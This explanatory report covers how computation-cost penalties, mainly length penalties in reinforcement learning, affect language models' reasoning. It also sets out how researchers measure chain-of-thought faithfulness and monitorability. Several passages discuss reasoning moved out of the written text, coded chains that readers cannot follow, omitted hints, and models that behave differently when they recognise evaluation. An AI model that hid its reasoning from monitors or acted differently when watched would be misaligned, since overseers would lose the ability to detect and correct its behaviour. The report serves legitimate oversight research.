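# How Computation-Cost Penalties Change Model Reasoning and Its Legibility

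## The three costs: words written, layers used and units active

A computation-cost penalty lowers a neural network's score during training according to how much computation the network uses. Developers of large language models can penalize the length of the text a model writes while it works on a problem, the number of processing layers it runs for each piece of text, or the number of internal units and connections it uses. They usually do this to save money and time. The penalties may also change both the written reasoning and the internal patterns of numbers that people can study to learn how a model reached an answer.

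### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with a vocabulary of 196,608. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

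Nearly all current language models are transformers. An embedding step turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), a stack of layers processes the vectors, and an output step turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token. In each layer, an attention part brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

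Layers pass information to later layers through a vector at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so at any point it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Information stays in it unless a later layer cancels it out. A feed-forward part typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many units as there are dimensions could have written to the stream. This crowding is a large part of why the internal vectors are hard to read.

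A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, from embedding to probabilities. It yields the prediction for one new token.

### Why writing a token buys a further step

Within a forward pass, what one layer computes is available only to the layers above it. Attention can carry a result from an earlier position to a later one, but not down to a lower layer. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in one pass, however long the prompt is. Sampling a token gets around this limit by turning the top layer's output into a piece of text, which enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer.

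A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. Suppose someone lists a hundred shuffles of five cups and asks where each cup ends up. A model that must answer at once has to combine all hundred shuffles in one pass. If it instead writes down the arrangement after every shuffle, each pass only has to read the last arrangement, apply one more shuffle and write the result.

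In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this kind of task (composing permutations) and on three others. One of these, modular addition, splits easily into parts that a network can compute in parallel, and a single layer could solve its simplest case without any written steps. The other three tasks must be done in sequence, according to standard conjectures. Transformers that answered these directly either needed a very large number of layers or failed. With a chain of thought, they succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

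The same work describes the effect mathematically. Without a chain of thought, the model's fixed number of layers limits how many serial steps it can take. With *T* written tokens, the limit rises to *T*, and a transformer of constant depth can then compute anything that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can. How much this adds depends on how *T* compares with the length of the input, *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of tokens proportional to log *n* barely helps. A number proportional to *n* is enough for every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one pass over the input, including the cups problem. If *T* can grow as a polynomial in *n*, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*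 (2026) gives the same general picture and also cites lower bounds on the number of written tokens a transformer needs for several natural algorithmic problems.

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and reveal little about what training will find. They do imply that, for some problems, a developer cannot shorten the chain of thought below a certain length and keep the same answers.

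Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These are elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, not reasoning steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific and fairly permissive standard for what counts as an interpretable step. Measured this way, the depth of models with public weights mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly. The paper also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

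Their measure deliberately ignores ordinary post-training, including aggressive length penalties, even where these make the text illegible. A length penalty may therefore lead the model to use more of its existing capacity for unwritten reasoning, but it does not increase that capacity. Increasing it takes a different architecture, such as one that loops its internal state back through the layers without turning it into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this approach with written reasoning.

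### Reward minus cost

Models learn to write long and useful chains of thought largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model produces several responses to the same problem, and a program scores each one, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) uses a variant in which a response counts as better if it scores above the average of the other responses to that problem.

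Only the final answer counts towards this score. A correct answer after 50 tokens earns the same as a correct answer after 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes, and so the training gives the model no reason to be brief. A cost penalty supplies one. In its general form:

reward = task score − λ × cost

The coefficient λ sets how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for a given reduction in computation. At λ = 0, this is the ordinary training just described. A higher λ allows a larger loss of accuracy for the same reduction.

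Suppose a model gives four correct responses to a problem, two short and two long, and the penalty lowers their rewards from 1 to 0.9 for the short ones and 0.6 for the long ones. If each reward is compared with the average of the other three, each short response gets an advantage of +0.2 and each long one −0.2. The update therefore makes the long responses less likely, even though they are correct. Without the penalty, all four would have scored 1, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. So on problems a model already solves reliably, the training signal comes only from the penalty.

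What differs between the penalties is the quantity in the cost term.

A length penalty is based on the number of tokens in the response. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers combined a linear length penalty with an adjustable effort setting. The setting fixes a token budget, and a response that runs out of budget gets no reward for correctness.

A depth penalty increases with the number of layers the model uses per token. In *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) enabled a model to stop partway through its layers and predict the next token from there, then penalised it for the average layer at which it stopped.

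Sparsity pressure penalises the number of active units or non-zero weights. Developers usually add this penalty to the error that training minimises, so its sign is reversed but the logic is the same. Often they set a fixed limit instead. Solar Open 2, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many parallel sub-networks. It uses 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters, or 6%, on each token. Such a limit is less flexible than a penalty because it is the same for easy and hard tokens.

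### What the savings are worth

The case for penalizing each token is mostly economic. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that a company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but pays for inference, or running the finished model, at every use. It also gives an example of how much shorter outputs can save. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on a low effort setting. The cost fell only about threefold because each of the newer model's tokens was more expensive, so the entire saving came from using fewer tokens. Long responses also take disproportionately more computation. As Arora and Zanette explain, the work done by attention grows with the square of the sequence length,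 and the memory that holds earlier tokens grows in proportion to the length.

The incentive to have models write less remains even though AI is, by some measures, getting cheaper very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. Prices per token have fallen much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and that all of this came from better models arriving at similar prices. The posted price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year. Zhu's data do not establish a decline in the price per completed task, although they include too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold figure. For a customer who has settled on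 a model, then, the obvious way to pay less is to have it write less. Limited supply may add to the incentive. Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming*, judges that a shortage of computing capacity is probably near if present trends continue, and that it may lead companies to put more work into efficient serving.

Researchers have more mixed reasons for penalizing layers used and units active. Skipping layers and leaving most weights idle both save arithmetic on every token, and idle weights keep a model as large as Solar Open 2 affordable to run. But Pavlova and colleagues penalize depth for safety. They want less hidden computation and more written reasoning, and would accept longer responses to get it. Some researchers likewise encourage sparsity in the hope that a network with fewer working parts will be easier to understand.

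### Where the missing work goes

That safety proposal is based on the substitution hypothesis, the idea that penalizing one channel of computation moves work into the channels that are not penalized. The hypothesis applies to all three penalties, and we test it in the rest of this report.

A length penalty should lead a model to carry out in its activations steps that it used to write as text, a change known as internalisation. Models seem to have some spare capacity for this. Training optimises each forward pass for later tokens as well as the next one, and Pavlova and colleagues cite evidence that models use the spare capacity of easy tokens to prepare for tokens several positions later. A model could also pack more into each token it still writes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) states that efficiency training puts pressure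 on the length of the chain of thought but not on its content.

A depth penalty should do the reverse. If layers are penalized and tokens are not, a model does better by using fewer layers per token and writing more tokens. A sparsity penalty should instead shift computation within the network, concentrating the same work in fewer units or connections.

The work that a penalty removes may never have been needed, or the model may have internalised it and still do it within a forward pass. Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a length penalty and cut its tokens by about half on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH set, tokens fell by 30% and accuracy by one percentage point. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, tokens fell by 16% and accuracy rose slightly. Larger cuts on easier problems are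 what one would expect if the model had been padding, but also if it had internalised the work, because the short sums in an easy problem are the most likely to fit inside a forward pass.

The other rival explanation is that the model no longer does work it needed to do, in which case its answers get worse. *ExpThink* (2026) reports such a case with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under the harshest setting, a correct but long-winded response received the same zero reward as a wrong one, and the model learned to give very short responses that were less accurate. Relaxing the penalty restored some of the accuracy. The theory of serial computation implies that accuracy must eventually fall, because a problem can need more steps than the layers and the remaining tokens can carry out.

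The same model could drop padding on the easiest problems, do steps internally instead of writing them out on somewhat harder ones, and start getting the hardest ones wrong. Accuracy scores show only the last of these changes. To tell whether a missing step was unnecessary or is now done internally, researchers need evidence from inside the network or a test of whether the remaining text still accounts for the answer.

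## Legible, faithful, monitorable, interpretable: four properties and how each is measured

Someone who reads a chain of thought may want to follow it, to learn why the model gave its answer, to catch the model misbehaving, or to find out which parts of the reasoning contributed to the answer. A chain of thought can serve one of these aims without serving the others.

A chain of thought is legible if a reader can follow it easily, whether or not it is true to the model. It is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. It is monitorable for a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task or flattering the user, if an observer can detect that property by reading the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitorability as a property of the model and the monitor together, because a better monitor can detect more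 in the same text. A chain of thought, or a pattern of activity inside the network, is interpretable to the extent that a person can work out from it what each part contributes to the output.

A text can be clear and still be wrong about the cause of an answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a self-driving car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle required going straight on both times, so something else must have determined the model's choice.

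In the opposite case, nobody can read the text, but the model's answer depends on it. Suppose a model tracks the shuffled cups from the previous section by writing each arrangement in its own code. Researchers could discover that the answer depends on this text without understanding it. In the filler-token test, they replace the whole chain with three dots and ask for the answer again. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, count such a chain as faithful. This is a weak sense of the word, because reading the coded chain would still not show how the model got its answer.

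A text can also omit most of the working and still include what an observer needs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* describes a model whose chains became about 70% shorter after training. Even the shortest ones opened with the user's profile. In one, the model noted that Greg was left-leaning and might therefore stress the drawbacks of aggressive export controls. That remark is nearly all an observer needs to check for flattery.

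### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness is to plant a cause and look for it in the text. Researchers put a multiple-choice question to the model, then put it again with a hint towards a different option, for instance a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option and examine the chains of thought from those. The score is a conditional probability:

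faithfulness = P(the chain acknowledges the hint | the model switched to the hinted answer)

If the model switches its answer on 200 questions and acknowledges the hint on 80 of them, its score is 40%. The score counts only questions where the model switches, because if it ignored the hint, there is nothing to disclose.

The measured rate of faithfulness depends on what counts as acknowledging the hint. Arora and Zanette searched the text for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of experiments by Luc Feron and a colleague, instead used a language model as a judge and required the chain to present the answer as depending on the hint. If a model writes that the professor prefers B, says it will think independently, and then arrives at B, a keyword search would count the chain as faithful and the stricter judge would not. The stricter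 judgment seems right, because the hint did change the answer and a reader of the chain would conclude that it had not. The two methods gave very different rates for the same models, and the rates also differed greatly when the hint was moved from the start of the prompt to the middle or the end.

Judges that are supposed to apply the same definition also disagree. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six types of hint and found acknowledgement rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared several ways of classifying the 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. When the hint was a user's opinion, an automated pipeline classed 883 cases as faithful that a judge built on Claude Sonnet classed as unfaithful, and the reverse happened in only 2 cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 means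 two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge. Rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly, although comparing two models under the same judge and prompts may still be informative.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can omit a hint without being unfaithful. It compresses a large distributed computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete without being inaccurate. They tested this by sampling 128 chains per question, reasoning that if hints are mostly left out through this compression, some samples should include them. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one chain in 16 acknowledged it was close to 90% for a small Gemma model but below 50% for two Llama models. Extra samples hardly helped when hints were hidden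 in metadata or marked by black squares. Their argument therefore holds for some hints and some models. Even in those cases, a monitor has only the chain the model actually wrote, which may omit the hint.

Their other evidence comes from the filler-token test. Among chains that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, replacing the text with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In those cases, the model was using its written reasoning even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint might act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, so that no single place in the text would be the natural one to mention it.

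The test also works only on models that follow wrong hints. Recent Claude models still do, though less often than older ones did. Mayne and colleagues argue that models will stop following wrong hints as they improve, which would leave the test with nothing to measure.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose a measure of faithfulness that doesn't require the model to misbehave. It is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

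The model first answers a question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the question and the answer and guesses what the first model will conclude about a slightly different patient. It then makes the same guess with the explanation in view. Finally, the researchers put the second patient to the first model and check both guesses. Over many such pairs, this gives the predictor an accuracy with the explanation and an accuracy without it. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

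NSG = (accuracy with the chain − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. A score of 1 means the predictor made no errors once it had the explanation, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means the explanation led to more errors.

*Efficient Reasoning Training* applied the measure to chains of thought. For Qwen3-8B, before any training for brevity, predictors were right 68.30% of the time without reading the chain and 77.76% after reading it. The gain is 9.46 points out of a possible 31.70, so NSG is about 0.30, meaning that reading the chain removed roughly 30% of the predictors' errors.

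An average of this kind includes cases where reading the chain made predictions worse. In one, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, and the model Olmo3-7B answered no for the low-risk patient and yes for the medium-risk patient. In its chain for the low-risk patient, the model considered genetic risk but set it aside and identified glucose as the main factor. All three predictors that read this chain wrongly predicted no for the medium-risk patient, while all three that had not read it predicted correctly.

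A model's inconsistency limits its NSG, however good its explanations are. Suppose a model, asked the same question repeatedly, answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. A predictor does best by always guessing A, which is right 60% of the time. If predictors already reach 50% without the chain, the highest possible NSG on that question is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Researchers estimate this ceiling by sampling the model's answer to each question several times and scoring a hypothetical predictor that always guesses the most common answer. The ceiling was 66.4% for Qwen3-8B. Mayne and colleagues found ceilings of 77.8% and 91.0% for two larger models that both scored about 35%, so inconsistency explained less than half of their shortfall from 100%. When researchers compare a model before and after a length penalty, its NSG may fall because training made its answers less consistent, even if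 its chains remain as informative.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, Mayne and colleagues found NSG scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. They mostly tested explanations written for the user, but reached the same conclusion with chains of thought. They then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations still achieved around nine tenths of the original score, so most of the NSG score in these tasks could come from a sensible discussion of the case, without any insight into the particular model.

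The result may not carry over to other tasks either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test on open-ended explanations, using five predictors of varying strength. Explanations from two Qwen models didn't help the predictors before the models received further training. After that training, the models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, which helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones.

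### Scoring a monitor: g-mean²

OpenAI's evaluations use a score called g-mean², which penalises false alarms as well as misses, because a monitor that reported a hint in every text would never miss one but would be useless. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula and examines what the score measures.

The model answers the same question many times without a hint and many times with one. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, used 30 responses of each kind. A monitor reads each chain and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. Some responses would have contained the hinted answer anyway, and nobody can tell which. But the two rates do reveal the smallest share that the hint must have caused:

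R = (rate with the hint − rate without) / rate with the hint

Suppose the model chooses B 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. Then R = (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6, so out of every 100 B answers given with the hint, at least 60 are due to the hint. If the monitor flags 45 of those 100 answers, its adjusted sensitivity is 45 / 60 = 0.75. Adjusted sensitivity is capped at 1.

The other part of the score is specificity, the rate at which the monitor correctly stays silent. Researchers calculate it once for responses that saw the hint but did not follow it, and once for responses that never saw it. The full score is

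g-mean² = adjusted sensitivity × √(specificity with the hint × specificity without)

With both specificities at 0.9, the example scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines g-mean² more simply, as sensitivity times specificity.

Fu and colleagues show that the adjusted sensitivity is optimistic because it assumes that all 45 of the monitor's flags fell on answers the hint had caused. In the worst case, 40 of them fell on the answers that would have been B regardless, leaving 5 correct detections out of 60. The monitor's true success rate on answers the hint caused could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 75%, and collecting more responses would not necessarily narrow the range. The two bounds are equal only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. The choice of formula can change a conclusion.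 After one attempt to train a small Qwen model to be more monitorable, its score on one task rose by 12 points under the usual formula and fell by 6 under the pessimistic one.

The choice of questions can also introduce error. Researchers can only use questions on which the hint had some effect, and with 30 responses an effect may appear by chance. The Beam evaluation used one set of responses to select the questions and a separate set to score them, so that chance effects did not inflate the result.

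OpenAI also describes evaluations without a planted hint. In some, human experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In others, researchers can check directly whether the model misbehaved, for example by cheating on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict whether it did from the chain of thought. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions and final answers alone. More capable monitors also did better on the same model, so a g-mean² score is hard to interpret without knowing which monitor was used.

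### Weak-to-strong legibility

Researchers have usually measured legibility by having people or strong language models rate how easy a text is to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, wanted a measure for when a weaker model has to check or learn from a stronger one. They gave a weak model the first part of a strong model's reasoning and had it finish the problem.

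The study collected 84,396 chains from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles, using problems that all the strong models had solved. Each chain was cut at many points, keeping anywhere from the first few percent of its steps to all of them. Weak models with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters then continued from each cut for up to 1,024 tokens. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the cuts. It is high if even an early part of the chain is enough for a weak model to reach the right answer.

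A chain that began with the answer would do very well on this score without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore report a second-order score, which measures how evenly the weak model's first successes are spread along the chain. It is 0 if the first success always comes at the same point and 1 if every point is equally likely. They also recalculated the first-order score using only the parts of each chain before the correct answer appeared. The ranking of the 12 models stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.84.

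GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models at 81%, came eleventh on first-order transfer utility. Its chains were fairly short and contained the least repetition. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which wrote long and repetitive chains, came first. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that capable and efficient models tend to be harder for weak ones to follow, but the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate. The ranking largely held after correcting for length, so length doesn't fully explain it. A concise chain can be pleasant for an expert to read and still skip steps that a weaker reader needs, which is a reason to be careful about calling a model "legible" when a penalty has made it brief.

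### Do important steps look important?

Even a reader who follows every step may not know which of them mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this directly. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step and had it finish from there 50 times, counting how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is the change in that probability when the step is added:

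advantage = P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model checked for a mistake twice, in two sentences that look equally important to a reader. The first time, it considered an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not change. The second time, it checked the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

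Du and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with extended thinking off. Each model gave 10 responses to each of 180 mathematics problems. They call a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the same answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps qualified.

Du and colleagues then had language models identify these steps from the text. They scored these judges by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a random ranking of the steps would get about 0.02. Because 50 samples give only a rough estimate of each step's importance, the practical ceiling was around 0.6 rather than 1, even for a perfect judge. The best untrained judge, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Judges trained on measured examples reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with a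 wrong final answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with a right one. The higher scores may overstate the judges' ability, because wrong answers often appeared suddenly in the last step, and a judge could do well just by flagging that step. Larger trained judges were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains little of the information the judges were missing. These results come from small models doing mathematics and may not hold for larger models or other kinds of reasoning.

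Du and colleagues also used their method to examine the hint test. They gave the smallest model, with thinking on, 100 moral judgements from the Scruples dataset. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the responses without a cue, but in only 15% of those with a cue that favoured one answer. So in most of the cued responses, no step changed the outcome much, including any step that mentioned the cue. A model can therefore pass the hint test by acknowledging a hint in text that has little effect on its answer.

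However, a step with a low advantage can still be necessary, so it is not safe to shorten a chain by deleting every such step. In the cups problem, the model needs each written arrangement to work out the next. But a capable model stopped just before writing an arrangement would almost always write the same one when it resumed, so the probability of the final answer would barely change and the step's advantage would be close to zero.

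### What the scores leave open

The hint test covers only the influences that researchers plant. Most hints concern the answer to an exam question, and a model that mentions a professor's opinion may be less open about an aim it has reason to hide. g-mean² has the same limitation when it relies on hints. OpenAI adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently.

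A model can have a good NSG and still give some very bad explanations. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong guess. Successful prediction also does not establish how the network reached its answer, since two different procedures can agree on nearly all similar cases. Transfer utility reveals even less about the mechanism, because it shows only that another model can use the text. That would be equally true of a textbook solution that the first model had memorised and copied out.

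For the same reason, none of these scores can show whether a model that has stopped writing a step now does it internally or never needed it. That requires evidence from the model's activations, such as the results of a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from them.

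## How length penalties work and what they remove first

Developers can penalize a model's token use in several ways, and the choice determines which responses the penalty affects. One reward favors shorter answers among all the correct ones, while another penalizes length only when a response passes a limit. The four rewards described here all start from a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

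### A penalty on correct answers

Arora and Zanette lower the reward of a correct response according to how long it is compared with the other correct responses to the same problem:

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / SD))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) are calculated from the lengths of the correct responses. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty and must be less than 1. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a response can't lose more than α, however long it is.

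Suppose the model gives four correct responses of 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens and one wrong response, and α is 0.2. The correct responses have a mean length of 900 tokens and an SD of about 224. The shortest is 300 tokens, or about 1.34 SDs, below the mean, and σ(−1.34) is about 0.21. Its reward is therefore 1 − 0.2 × 0.21, or about 0.96. The rewards for the other three, in order of length, are about 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84. The wrong response gets 0, whatever its length.

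When the group includes the wrong response, the four correct ones get advantages of about 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, so training makes even the longest of them more likely. Without the wrong response, the advantages are 0.08, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.08, and training makes the two longest responses less likely. So one wrong response is enough to make correctness the main thing the model learns from a problem.

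Because the comparison is relative, the model isn't penalized more for a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens than for an easy one that needs 500. But the pressure to shorten responses also continues however short they get. Four correct responses of 60, 80, 100 and 120 tokens would receive the same rewards as the four above.

Assuming that a model can learn any distribution over responses and that every problem has a correct response, Arora and Zanette prove that this reward does not reduce accuracy and that the best possible model gives the shortest correct response to every problem. For most mathematics problems, the shortest correct response is just the answer. The reward does not favour keeping the reasoning for its own sake, so written steps survive only if the model gets the answer wrong without them or if training stops before it has learned to drop them. Arora and Zanette stopped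 after only 100 training steps.

### Budgets, targets and comparisons within a group

A hard budget is simpler. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut off every training response at a limit of *L* tokens before scoring it:

reward = 1 if the first *L* tokens contain a correct final answer, otherwise 0

This penalises only responses that run past the limit. A correct response within the limit earns a reward of 1, however short it is. Hou and colleagues stated the limit in the prompt and tightened it in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Each stage started from the version of the model that wrote the shortest responses while keeping at least 90% of its original accuracy on past AIME problems.

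After the last stage of training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could write up to 32,768 tokens. It used an average of 1,938 on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, but 5,631 on AIME, far above the limit it had trained under. It had therefore learned to write less in general but still wrote more when a problem was hard. Across four sets of problems, its average length fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. QwQ-32B, a larger model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, went from 8,763 tokens to 4,494 and lost about three percentage points of accuracy.

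Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, gave the model a different target for each problem. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to the prompt and penalised any deviation from it:

reward = correct − α × |target − length|

They set α to 0.0003 and drew the targets at random from between 100 and 4,000 tokens. Being 100 tokens off target, in either direction, lowers the reward by 0.03. This reward is the only one of the four that penalises a correct response for being too short, so it can encourage padding. The length penalty also applies to wrong answers, and at the extremes a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. If the target is 100 tokens, a correct response of 3,500 tokens scores 1 − 1.02 = −0.02, while a wrong response of exactly 100 tokens scores 0. The sigmoid penalty can't produce this reversal, because a correct answer always scores at least 1 − α.

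Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version in which the target is a maximum. Only correct answers earn a reward, which is larger the further their length is below the target. A correct answer exactly on target earns 0.5. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a developer training its own model with both rewards, using the exact version for about 300 steps and then the maximum version for about 100.

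The fourth reward comes from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* gives it as:

reward = correct + β × s, where s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The shortest and longest lengths are taken from all responses to the same problem, right or wrong. A correct response gains reward if its length is closer to the shortest and loses reward if it is closer to the longest. For a wrong response, *s* can't rise above zero, so the model loses reward for a long wrong answer but gains nothing for a short one.

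The table applies the four rewards to the same group, with a wrong response of 1,200 tokens. The budget and the target are both 1,000 tokens, and β is 0.2.

| Response | Sigmoid penalty | Hard budget | Prompted target | Group-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0.96 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | 0.92 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.88 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
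| Correct, 1,200 tokens | 0.84 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, 1,200 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

The hard budget treats the 1,200-token correct response like the wrong one. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a softer variant, in which the penalty starts at a lower threshold and grows gradually up to the cutoff.

Penalising wrong answers for their length may make training less stable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that length penalties tend to make accuracy collapse abruptly, often early in training. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites evidence that applying the penalty only to correct answers can prevent this, but describes the reason as an open question. Perhaps a model penalised for long failures learns to give up quickly on problems it can't solve, and then also gives up on some it could have solved with more work.

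### Why a small coefficient can act like a large one

Many developers train with GRPO, an algorithm that usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This keeps the updates from different problems on a similar scale. Arora and Zanette found that the division can also make the penalty's coefficient irrelevant.

If the group contains only the four correct responses, without the wrong one, their rewards at α = 0.2 differ from the group's average by about 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.06, and the standard deviation is 0.044. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest response an advantage of about 1.32. Reducing α to 0.02 makes both the differences and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the shortest response still has an advantage of about 1.32.

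Arora and Zanette give a general version of the argument. If all responses are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The advantage of the best response is then

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

and α has cancelled out. A single wrong answer prevents this, because the difference between right and wrong then accounts for most of the standard deviation. In the five-response example, the advantages of the shortest and longest correct answers differ by about 0.32 at α = 0.2 and only 0.03 at α = 0.02. When all the answers are correct, they differ by 2.65 at either setting.

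Arora and Zanette trained a model with α = 0.05, once with the division and once without. With the division, responses shortened faster than the model could adapt and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out of their method. The problem should get worse as training succeeds, since a better model produces more groups in which every answer is correct. A hard budget avoids the problem because correct responses within the limit all earn 1, which leaves no difference to magnify. With a prompted target, the problem also occurs in groups where every answer is wrong, because only length distinguishes those responses too.

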